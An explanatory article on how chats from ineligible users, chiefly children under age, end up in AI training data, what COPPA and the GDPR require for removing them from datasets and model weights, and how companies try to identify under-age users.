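# Removing training data from users who were never eligible to consent

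## How the conversations of ineligible users become training data

AI companies train their chatbots partly on users' conversations. Some of those users could not validly consent to this, most often because they were children, and privacy law may then require the company to remove their data. Deleting a stored conversation is easy, but removing what a model has already learned from it is harder because the model contains no record of what it learned from each user. Researchers have developed methods for removing such data from a model, regulators have ordered companies to destroy whole models, and in 2026 the problem came up in disputes over the companion service Character.AI and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

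An ineligible user is someone whose consent to the use of their data was invalid from the start. For example, a twelve-year-old girl might sign up for ChatGPT with a birth date that makes her nineteen, because OpenAI does not allow users under 13. Over the next seven months, she asks about fractions, a falling-out with her best friend, her parents' divorce and the tablets she takes for epilepsy. Then her mother finds the account and writes to the company. By then, copies of the chats and material derived from them may exist well outside the account.

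### From the account to the dataset

Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects the date of birth the user gave, her prompts, any files, pictures or recordings she uploads, and log data such as her IP address and the time of each request. It keeps the conversations until she deletes them. At this first stage, all the stored data is still linked to one account, so an engineer who knows the account can find all of it.

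Some of the conversations are then used for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT learns from its users' conversations unless they opt out, and a girl who has told the service she is nineteen gets this adult default. OpenAI writes that it "may" use content, so not every chat is necessarily included, and it gives no figure for the share it selects.

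Developers then filter the text. OpenAI reduces the personal information in its training datasets and removes duplicates, because a model is more likely to repeat a passage that appears many times in its training data, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

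The same clean-up includes removing names, and companies differ in how much they disclose about this step. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from six American developers. Only Microsoft described removing particular identifiers from chats before training, including names, phone numbers, street addresses and email addresses. Removing all of those from the girl's chats would still leave the divorce, the epilepsy and the quarrel. For this reason, King and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully anonymise chat data.

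De-identification also makes chats harder to remove from training data. When a user allows training, OpenAI may strip the identifying details from her chats and separate them from her account. Its promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days does not cover copies it has already treated this way. OpenAI also promises not to re-identify such data unless the law requires it. This protects the girl from a curious employee, but it also removes the label the company could have used to find her chats in the dataset later.

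People read some of the chats. OpenAI lets authorised staff look at conversations to improve its models, unless the user has opted out, and King and colleagues found that Google's policies also describe human review. They also cite news reports in which contract workers for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. A reviewer typically compares two answers to the same question and marks the better one, or writes a better answer. Either way, an adult employee creates new data, called labels, about a child's conversation.

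Users also create labels when they rate answers. At OpenAI, a thumbs up or thumbs down can send the entire conversation to training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training*. A twelve-year-old who gives a funny joke a thumbs up has probably not thought about what happens to the conversation.

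### What training does with the text

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to calculate which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. OpenAI gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". An untrained model predicts the next token at random. The training program compares the prediction with the token that followed in the original text and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable. In symbols, it replaces the weights *w* with *w* − *η*∇*L*, where *L* is the error (usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token), ∇*L* is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and *η* is a small step size.

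The program repeats this a huge number of times, each time starting from the weights the earlier steps left. The girl's chats changed many weights slightly, and later examples changed the same weights again, in slightly different ways than they would have without her chats. The effect of her chats is therefore not confined to a separate part of the model, which causes most of the difficulty of removing it.

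OpenAI adds that its models keep no copies of the data they learn from. This is a fair description of the model file, which contains numbers rather than sentences. But King and colleagues point to research in which models memorised personal data and reproduced it, so a model may still be able to reproduce a sentence from its training data.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the first and much larger stage, the model learns to continue text of every kind, mostly from the web and licensed collections. It can then write fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training, which often uses conversations and ratings of answers, teaches it to respond to requests. Chats can in principle be used at either stage, though records of real people asking real questions are most obviously valuable in post-training. During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of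 the model's weights at a given moment, and any checkpoint saved after the model trained on the girl's chats also carries their effect.

In post-training, a chatbot can learn from a conversation directly, by imitating it, or indirectly, through a reward model, which is a separate model that reads a question and an answer and returns a score. Engineers train the reward model on the reviewers' comparisons. If answer A gets the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, a common method takes the probability that a person prefers A to be 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)), and adjusts the reward model's weights until these probabilities fit the reviewers' choices. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. So a reviewer's judgement of the girl's chat can influence the chatbot even if the chatbot itself never trained on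 anything she wrote.

Synthetic data is further removed from the original chats. OpenAI says that it increasingly uses its models to generate training material such as prompts and examples in other languages. If fifty invented chats were modeled on a real one about a parents' divorce, a search by user would miss them because they wouldn't be in any account. Distillation adds another step, in which engineers train a second model, usually a smaller and cheaper one, on the outputs of the first. The second model may reproduce behavior that the first learned from the girl's chats, even though its own training set contains none of those chats.

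Anything made from the data is a derivative of it, including the labels, the synthetic text, the reward model, the chatbot's weights and the distilled model. A given chat may not contribute to all of these, and most chats probably have only a tiny effect on each. But a company that searches only its chat database won't find any of these derivatives.

### Who was never eligible

The girl's case differs from that of an adult who changes his mind. A man of forty who agrees to training in March and withdraws in October was able to agree in March, so the company had his permission to train on his conversations until he withdrew. A rule that lets it keep the models it trained in those months is at least coherent. If the girl's agreement was never valid, the company had no basis for any use that relied on it, starting from the first day.

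Under an opt-out system, the company uses the data by default until the user tells it to stop. At OpenAI, opting out applies only to new conversations, so a user who opts out in month seven does not withdraw the conversations from the first six months. An ineligible user may never change the setting, which is not evidence that she agreed.

A person's data can also enter training through someone else's chat. Anthropic can train on a whole conversation, including material that a user copies into it. A father who pastes in his son's school report may be an eligible user, but the son has no account and has agreed to nothing. Removing the son's data means finding that passage within his father's conversation. An ineligible child's own chats can likewise contain information about her friends and parents.

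Companies can argue that they may not need consent. OpenAI justifies its use of personal information in training data by "legitimate interests", a ground in European law that lets a company use personal information without the person's agreement if the company's purpose outweighs the intrusion. King and colleagues found that every developer in their sample that referred to that law made the same claim. If this claim holds for a child's chats, invalid consent weakens the company's position less. How far the claim holds, and the age below which a child can't give valid consent, depend on the country.

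Some ineligible users are adults with advanced dementia or a severe intellectual disability, who may lack the legal capacity to accept terms of service but still be able to type. They are in some ways harder to deal with than children, because they have no false birth date to discover and their capacity can fluctuate, so one person's agreement might be valid in spring and void by autumn. A child's eligibility can also change while she uses a service. If our twelve-year-old turned thirteen in her fifth month of use, and the legal limit is thirteen, her chats from before and after that birthday need separate treatment.

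### What the companies' policies provide

The table lists the policies of five large developers. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic come from the companies' own pages, except for Anthropic's age limit and default, which come from King and colleagues. The other three rows also come from King and colleagues and describe policies as of May 2025, so details may have changed.

| Company | Minimum age | Training on chats by default | Teenagers' chats | Retention |
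|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | Yes, with an opt-out | Linked accounts: training on by default, a parent can turn it off | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | 18 | Yes, with an opt-out | No users under 18 | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Google | Some children under 13 admitted from May 2025 | Yes | Ages 13 to 18 only if they opt in | 18 months by default, 3 years for chats that reviewers have read |
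| Meta | 13 | Yes, with no clear opt-out | No separate rule, so probably included | No fixed limit |
| Microsoft | Accepts ages 13 to 18 | Yes, with an opt-out | Signed-in users under 18 excluded | Periodic deletion |

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and manage some of its settings, including whether the teenager's chats can be used for training. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed that setting as off by default. The later version, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, lists it as on, as does Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*. The help pages give no reason for the change. While the accounts are linked, a teenager cannot change a setting that the parent manages, so training stays on unless the parent notices the setting and turns it off. In August 2026 OpenAI opened a separate service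 for ages 13 to 17. Its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), does not mention whether those users' chats are used to train models.

Anthropic's rule looks the simplest, since it bars everyone under 18, but King and colleagues noted that the company did not verify ages before letting users open accounts. Since July 2026, its policy has allowed it to demand identity documents and selfies from some users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

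None of these differences helps the girl much. Anthropic's ban, Google's opt-in and Microsoft's exclusion all depend on the age the company has on record, which for her is nineteen. They protect children who give their real age or whom the company identifies in time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* says that when the age-prediction system changes its estimate, the account moves to the teenagers' service and stays active. The page doesn't mention the chats from when OpenAI still thought the user was an adult.

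King and colleagues want developers to ask users before training on their chats, and never to include children by default. In Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, her testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, King makes a similar demand for all users. Asking first would probably shrink the problem, because most people leave defaults alone, so far fewer chats would be used for training. But it would not solve the girl's case, because if she had clicked "yes", her consent would have been as invalid as her acceptance of the terms.

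Anthropic says that a conversation a user deletes disappears from the chat history at once, is removed from back-end storage within 30 days, and is left out of future training. But Anthropic's *How long do you store my data*, as of October 2025, adds that when a user withdraws permission, the data stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way. OpenAI promises to investigate reports of a child under 13 and, "if appropriate", to delete the child's personal data from its systems, but its policy does not extend that promise to model weights. King and colleagues report no commitment from Google, Meta or Microsoft to change a trained model after a deletion, and they note that a developer may keep benefiting from data it no longer stores.

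### Four meanings of removal

When a company replies to the girl's mother that it has removed her daughter's data, she cannot tell from the reply what the company did.

The company may have deleted the stored chats, which is what deletion ordinarily means and what companies mostly promise in their policies. Done properly, this includes backups and the de-identified copies in training datasets, which a search by account will miss. But the chats are also the best available description of what has to be removed from the models, so a company that deletes them on the first day may have nothing left to search the datasets with.

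The company may have left the chats out of future training. The next model then learns nothing from them directly, though it can still learn from them indirectly if the company reuses an old reward model or old synthetic data. The current model does not change. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, suggests that companies could handle removal requests in batches whenever they retrain, perhaps once a year, and that policymakers could set the deadlines. Under this scheme, the girl's chats would continue to influence the current model's answers until it was replaced.

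The company makes a much stronger claim if it says it has removed the influence of her chats from its existing weights. The standard of comparison is the model it would have had if it had trained on everything except her chats. It can build that model by retraining, which is expensive and requires finding all the chats first. Or it can alter the present weights and hope to end up close to that model. Liu says this usually means a few more training steps, chosen by rule of thumb, with no guarantee about the original data.

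Finally, the company may only have stopped the model from repeating what she wrote. It can do this with a filter on the outputs or with extra training in refusing requests for private details, which OpenAI already gives its models. What she wrote still influences the weights, and the protection lasts only until someone finds a way round it. The easiest method is to instruct the model to act as if it did not know something. Liu points out that this works best for famous subjects. For an obscure person, the instruction has to describe the private facts it forbids, and the model may then leak them from the instruction.

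## What the law requires when consent was never valid

How much the girl's mother can demand depends first on where she lives. In the United States the main law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998. In the European Union it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under either law she can usually get the stored chats deleted. Neither law mentions model weights, so it is open to argument whether the duty to delete extends to them.

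### When COPPA applies

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects only children under 13, so it doesn't cover a 14-year-old or an adult who lacks the capacity to consent. Before a company collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information, it must notify the parents and obtain verifiable parental consent. To verify consent, the company must use a method reasonably designed to show that the person agreeing is the child's parent. For example, a parent might enter credit card details, or send a photo of an identity document and a picture of her face for comparison. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes the detailed rule and enforces it.

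The rule covers any service directed to children. If children are not its main audience, the service may ask visitors their age and apply the rule only to those who say they are under 13, as the FTC (2025) explains in its commentary on the latest amendments. It must ask neutrally, without presetting an adult age or encouraging visitors to lie. The rule covers a service for the general public, which ChatGPT probably is, only if the service has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13 or if part of it is directed to children.

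A company has actual knowledge only if it knows that a user is a child, not if it merely should have guessed. The girl's questions about fractions and her best friend might make an attentive reader doubt her stated age, but nobody at the company may have read them. If a reviewer had read a message about her twelfth birthday, the company would find it much harder to claim it didn't know. Otherwise, it first knew when it received her mother's letter, and its seven months of collecting her data and training on it may not have violated any American children's privacy rule, even though she could not validly consent.

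A company therefore has a reason not to find out that a user is a child, because it can keep the account and train on the chats until it knows, after which it needs a parent's consent to continue. During the FTC's consultation, a certification programme called kidSAFE warned that the cost of new security duties could lead small companies to "turn a blind-eye to children users". The FTC answered that kidSAFE had given no evidence for this, and the warning was about security costs rather than training. But the incentive comes from the knowledge standard, so it would exist without the new costs.

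The amendments left that incentive in place. Some commenters wanted services that rely on stated ages to check them by a second method, but the FTC declined to require this because it lacked evidence about the benefits and burdens. Another commenter asked the FTC to let services estimate visitors' ages from photographs without first getting parental consent. The FTC did not add that exception either, so a service risked breaking the rule if it asked a child for a selfie to check her age.

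### The amended rule and AI training

The FTC published the amended rule on 22 April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with nearly all of it. The old rule let a company keep a child's information for as long as was reasonably necessary. The new one also bars keeping it indefinitely. The company must publish a written policy that gives its purposes for collecting the data, its business need for keeping it, and a date or period for deletion. Several companies asked to keep some things forever, such as game scores or the files of customers with lifetime subscriptions. The FTC refused, though it lets companies keep data for a fixed period after a child last uses the service.

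The FTC had also proposed to forbid keeping the data for a "secondary purpose". An advertising trade group asked whether improving a product would count as one, and the FTC dropped the phrase. It explained that a company may collect children's information for several purposes, including improving its service, if it lists them all and sets a deadline for deleting the information. A developer could presumably list training as a form of improvement. On this reading, the retention rule limits how long a developer can store the chats but doesn't stop it from training a model on them.

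The FTC is stricter about giving the data to someone else. A company must obtain separate parental consent before it discloses a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its commentary, the FTC says that disclosure "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral. A homework app that wants to send children's questions to an AI developer for training needs a parent's specific consent, and it can't shut out a child whose parent refuses. A court might give the statement about AI less weight because it is in the commentary, not the rule itself.

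A company that trains its own chatbot on its own users' chats discloses nothing to a third party, so the requirement of separate consent for disclosure does not apply. It still needs ordinary parental consent, because training is a use of the information, and it must tell the parent beforehand how it intends to use what it collects. The rule lets a parent accept collection and use while refusing disclosure, but it gives her no right to accept the chatbot while refusing the training. The FTC also forbids companies to demand more information than an activity reasonably requires, even with a parent's consent. This helps little here, since a chatbot cannot answer a child's question without receiving it.

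Some transfers may also fall outside the rule if names are removed. The FTC defines disclosure as the release of information "in identifiable form", so a company could argue that it doesn't need separate consent to pass on chats stripped of identifying details. The argument is weaker if the remaining text still identifies the child, as a story that mentions a divorce, epilepsy and a named school might.

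None of these forms of consent existed in the girl's case. Once her mother writes to the company, COPPA gives her the right to have the collected information deleted and to stop its further use. The mother could argue that the company uses her daughter's chats every time it runs a model trained on them. The company could answer that it has deleted the chats and is using only the model. The FTC has ordered some companies to destroy models, but its commentary on the amended rule does not settle this question. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2025), the FTC also did not explain whether the consent requirement for AI training covers data collected before the new rule took effect, what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent when the data is "already in the AI algorithm", or how the disposal duty applies to training data. A company that guesses wrong on these questions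 could face fines, which were up to $53,088 per violation in 2025.

### Whether a European company needs consent

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for every use of personal data, and consent is one of six. Under Article 8, a child can consent to an online service's use of her data from the age of 16, or from a lower age set by a member state, which cannot be below 13. For a younger child, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check this. A 12-year-old is therefore too young to consent by herself in any member state. Article 8 contains no exception for a company that believed a false birth date, so entering one would not make her consent valid.

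However, Article 8 applies only if the company relies on consent, and OpenAI relies on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national data protection authorities agree on common positions, sets out the test for legitimate interests in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). First, the company must have a lawful interest that is real and clearly stated, and developing a chatbot can be one. Second, using the data must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

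The girl's case is likely to depend on that last step. Under Article 6, the person's interests may prevail "in particular where the data subject is a child". The EDPB also tells authorities to consider what people could reasonably expect, given the kind of service and their relationship with the company. A twelve-year-old who asks a chatbot about her parents' divorce probably doesn't expect her messages to help build the next version. If the company weighed its interest against those of the adults it thought it was serving, it has not yet weighed it against a child's.

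A company can improve its position by protecting users better than the law requires. The EDPB suggests, for example, replacing names in the training set with invented ones, offering an unconditional opt-out before any training, and waiting between collecting the data and training on it. A delay would be particularly useful here, because if the company had waited eight months before using any chat, the mother's letter would have arrived before training began.

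The best precedent for the companies is a May 2025 ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, which held that Meta could train its AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The court found that Meta needed broad European data to build a system suited to European languages and cultures, and that users' rights did not outweigh this need, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). But the case concerned public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta said it would use only those of adults, according to the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025). Training on a child's private chats would be much harder to justify. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, personally thinks that companies need specific consent at least for data they have already collected, according to heise online's *Data protection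 officer finds Meta's AI training with user data "unbelievable"*.

The girl's epilepsy is a further problem for the company because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interests is not among them, and she was too young to give explicit consent, which is. The EDPB cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set. One message about her medication might therefore make it unlawful to use a whole batch of messages about fractions. The EDPB did not specify how this applies to AI training, and a strict reading would make it hard to train on any large collection of chats.

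On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. Its new Article 88bis would let companies develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests without asking for consent, the German news site KIberblick reports in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The privacy group noyb objects in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) that companies' interests would then automatically prevail, even for chats people wrote decades ago. If the new article keeps the whole test in Article 6, it also keeps that test's special mention of children. The changes are not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and must then agree on a text with the Council.

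### What her acceptance of the terms is worth

A company may also point out that the girl accepted its terms of use, which usually include permission to use what she writes. Whether that helps depends on local contract law. A void contract never has legal effect, while a voidable contract is valid until the person entitled to cancel it does so.

In most American states a minor's contract is voidable, meaning she can cancel it while she is under age or within a reasonable time afterwards, but the adult on the other side is bound until she does. A few kinds of contract are void, including some listed in California's Family Code. In Germany, a contract made by a child under seven is void. One made by a child between seven and seventeen without her parents' approval generally has no effect unless they approve it later, although there are exceptions for purchases with pocket money and for contracts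 that bring her only advantages.

If the girl's contract was void, the company never had her permission. If it was voidable, the company can argue that it had permission for seven months and trained lawfully during that time, as with an adult who later withdraws. Her mother can reply that cancelling a minor's contract generally undoes it from the beginning. But American courts do not always let a minor keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its terms. Partly for this reason, a federal court in Virginia held high-school students to the terms of Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that kept copies of their essays, in *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2008). Courts may also consider a false birth date, and states differ on how much it matters.

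Even a valid contract would not replace the parental consent that COPPA requires. Article 8 of the GDPR also separates consent from contract, leaving national contract law unchanged. In a country that sets the age of consent for data use at 13, a fourteen-year-old may validly consent to the use of her data even if she or her parents can still get out of the contract. The GDPR's allowance for data use that is necessary to perform a contract is a poor fit for training, because a chatbot can explain fractions to a girl without training on her question.

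### Whether the duty to erase reaches the weights

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can require a company to erase her personal data on any of several grounds, and two of them fit the girl's case. The first is that the company processed the data unlawfully. The second is that it collected the data when offering an online service to a child. She could use the second ground without proving that anything was unlawful, even if her mother had validly consented at the time. A company that relied on legitimate interests might answer that this ground doesn't apply, because it refers to Article 8, which is only about consent. If that argument succeeded, she would have to show that the training was unlawful.

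Article 17 covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. The stored chats clearly qualify, but European authorities have disagreed about whether a model's weights can be personal data too.

The EDPB concluded in December 2024 that a model's weights can contain personal data. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form, and it can relate to a person even if the encoding doesn't show who she is. A model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by asking it questions, whether on purpose or by accident. The test covers every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities must assess each model separately, and the company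 must produce the evidence. This helps the girl's mother, who has no means of testing the model herself.

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, had taken the opposite view five months earlier in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). A language model breaks text into tokens, so the invented name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns only that "ller" often follows "Mü". The authority considered this a fact about the German language, not about anyone called Mia Müller. The court cases on personal data had dealt with things like vehicle numbers and exam answers, which point to a particular person, unlike fragments of words. The Danish authority had similarly compared a model to a statistical report, which contains conclusions about many people but no data about any one of them.

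Hamburg also responded to experiments in which researchers made models repeat their training data. It argued that some of the apparent matches could be coincidences. An attacker would need the original training data to rule this out, along with considerable skill and money, and the attack may be illegal. Under European case law, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. Hamburg concluded that people could demand the correction or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model. It also concluded that unlawful training did not make it unlawful for someone else to use the model.

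The argument from tokens seems weak. A computer also stores an ordinary letter as small units that mean nothing separately, and the letter is still personal data because the computer can put them back together. The EDPB rightly tests whether anyone can get the information out again. Hamburg's point about effort is better, since most users could not carry out a serious attack. But a developer that has kept its training data already has what Hamburg thought so hard to obtain, and the EDPB counts the developer's means as well as those of outsiders. The result will still depend on the model and on how often a sentence appears in the training data.

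Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) seems to have given up its earlier view. The legal scholar Pesch (2025), citing two independent sources, reports that it did so expressly at the Cologne hearing on Meta. A few days after the judgment, the authority told Facebook and Instagram users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models and that an objection works only for future training. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), also accepts that language models can reproduce personal information word for word. Nolte, Finck and Meding argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) that a model that has memorised personal data can itself be personal data. The Digital Omnibus might not change this, since the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize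 Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

### What follows if the training was unlawful

Suppose the company had no legal ground for training on the girl's chats, and someone could still extract information about her from the model. According to the EDPB, if the same company runs the model, an order to delete her data would in principle also bar it from using that data in the model. Without such an order, authorities must decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the model's later use unlawful. If the company relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it.

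If another business runs the model, such as a publisher that has built a homework helper on it, that business must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model on unlawfully processed data. The EDPB expects a closer check where the risks are greater, and the business cannot ignore a finding by a court or authority that the developer broke the law. If the developer erases the girl's data, it may also have to tell its customers.

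If the developer trained the model unlawfully but the model is now anonymous, however, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it and that the earlier breach does not affect its operation. The girl's chats may have made the chatbot slightly better at comforting children whose parents are separating. The company may keep that improvement as long as nobody can get information about her out of the chatbot. The European duty therefore covers the information about her that remains in the weights, not every effect of her chats on the model. The authority can still fine the company for the original training, and national law may be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for instance, forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

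If an authority finds a breach, it can fine the company, temporarily restrict its processing, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, so the authority may consider the seriousness of the breach, the risk to the people concerned, the amount of data, the cost, and whether the company could remedy the breach by retraining. One girl's chats would hardly justify destroying a model that hundreds of millions of people use, but the chats of several hundred thousand children might, particularly if the company had ignored signs of their age.

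It is less clear whether anything short of retraining would count as erasure. In the law review article *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) examine techniques that alter a trained model or block some of its answers. They conclude that these often lack the precision to satisfy Article 17 fully, because traces of the data can remain and an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of it. They would still let regulators use these techniques as a partial remedy and reserve the destruction of whole models for serious cases. The EU's separate AI Act sets quality rules for the data behind high-risk systems. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) ask whether a company that repairs a dataset that broke those rules must also remove the effect of the bad data from models it has already trained. They leave the answer to legislators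 and the courts, and note that the same question arises under the GDPR.

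## Identifying users who were under age

Before a company can remove ineligible users' data, it has to find out who those users are. The girl's mother wrote to the company, but many parents never learn that their child's account exists. The company also needs evidence of age other than the birth date on record, because these children signed up with a false one. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 in the US from having open-ended chats, but a child can get around the rule by entering a fake birthday, according to a state complaint covered in The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*.

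### Parents, chats and identity documents

A parent's report is usually the best evidence, since a parent knows the child's real birth date. The company still has to check that the person reporting is the parent and find the right account, which may use a nickname and an email address the parent has never seen. A classmate could also send a false report to get someone's account closed. The main weakness is that each report identifies only one child, and only if a parent notices that the child is using the service.

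A company can also search its chats for statements such as "I'm twelve". The search returns conversations in which the user seems to give an age, with their dates. It will wrongly flag a novelist writing in a child's voice, or a father who pastes in his son's essay. It will also miss any child who never mentions her age.

An identity document gives an exact date of birth. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. If the user uploads a document, Persona reads the birth date and checks that the selfie matches the photo. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the document, according to its *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. A child might still pass with the document of an older sister who looks like her.

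The bigger problem with using the check to find children is that it mainly serves adults whom ChatGPT has mistaken for teenagers. The account settings don't offer it to users already identified as adults. The girl, who is nineteen according to her account, would have no reason to take it. Declining the check doesn't prove much either, since many adults have no passport or don't want to show one to a chatbot company.

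### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation software estimates a person's age in years from a photo. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests it on about eleven million photos of people whose ages are known. The photos were taken for visas, at immigration offices, at border crossings and after arrests. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best algorithm's average error on a set of visa photos fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years.

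The average does not show the large errors, which matter most when a service has an age limit. NIST therefore also tests a "challenge age", which is set well above the legal limit to leave a margin for error. With a limit of 18 and a challenge age of 25, the software accepts anyone it estimates to be 25 or older and sends everyone else to a further check. The table gives results for five of the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 update. The first column of figures comes from visa photos and the other two from immigration office photos.

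| Algorithm | Average error at age 12 | 17-year-olds judged 25 or older | 17-year-olds judged 28 or older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 1.5 years | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Cognitec 000 | 1.7 years | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Dermalog 001 | 2.6 years | 13.4% | 4.1% |
| Cyberlink 000 | 5.1 years | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu 001 | 6.4 years | 52.2% | 26.3% |

Raising the challenge age to 28 lets fewer minors through but sends more adults to the further check. The choice of algorithm matters even more. At a challenge age of 25, the worst algorithm in the table accepts about 27 times as many 17-year-olds as the best.

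Errors also depend on sex and origin. An algorithm from the company Yoti judged 9.0% of girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older, but only 1.2% of boys. One from Innovatrics made this mistake with 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and no 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. A company that relied on the Innovatrics algorithm would leave more of the East African girls' chats in its training data than the Eastern European boys'. Newer algorithms have narrowed such gaps. In NIST's May 2026 update, an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest error rate at a challenge age of 25, at 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

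Results from home selfies could be worse than NIST's. NIST did not test disguises, make-up or attempts to fool the camera, and most of the algorithms in its first round did worst on border photos taken with a webcam.

The software is also poorly suited to the American age limit of 13. Even the best algorithm in the table is off by an average of a year and a half at age 12, so a selfie can't reliably separate a twelve-year-old from a thirteen-year-old. In October 2024 a new Yoti algorithm, one of the most accurate at the time, placed only 57% of children aged 13 to 16 in that age group and wrongly placed 8.3% of those aged 8 to 12 in it, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

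### Predicting age from behaviour

A chatbot company can also predict age from data it already has. OpenAI began doing this across ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026, using a model that estimates whether a user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how use changes over time and the age the user gave. The current help page also lists the general topics of the chats. If the evidence is weak or incomplete, ChatGPT treats the user as a minor.

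OpenAI's announcement contains no error rates. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports a Wall Street Journal finding that the system at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week would be misclassified. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom ChatGPT had put in its teen mode, but it is unclear how often this happens. Anthropic and Character.AI do not appear to have published error rates for their systems.

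Behaviour is indirect evidence of age. The model may mistake a teacher who plans lessons every evening for a pupil, or a teenager who spends her nights on a programming project for an adult. It also has little data on new accounts.

The prediction is also too coarse for the girl's case. If the model correctly flags her as under 18, ChatGPT moves her to a service for ages 13 to 17, which she is also too young to use. A flag on a seventeen-year-old's account does not mean that the user's consent was invalid, since COPPA only covers children under 13 and the European age of consent for data use is at most 16. To identify whose consent was invalid, a company needs to recognise those younger ages and know each user's country. None of these methods would find an adult with dementia unless a relative reported the condition.

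### Choosing a threshold

A classifier like this usually gives each account a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it treats the user as a minor. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. Its classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It therefore flags 900,000 minors and 450,000 adults, and it misses 100,000 minors. A third of the flagged accounts belong to adults, because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

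A larger share of flags will be wrong when minors are rarer. If children under 13 held only 1% of the accounts, a classifier with the same error rates would flag 90,000 children and 495,000 older users, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong.

If the company lowers the threshold, it misses fewer minors but flags more adults. The table shows this for the original 10 million accounts, assuming that the scores of minors and adults form two bell curves of equal width.

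| Threshold | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 250,000 | about 110,000 |
| As in the example | 90% | 100,000 | 450,000 |
| Low | 97% | 30,000 | about 1.33 million |
| Very low | 99% | 10,000 | about 2.47 million |

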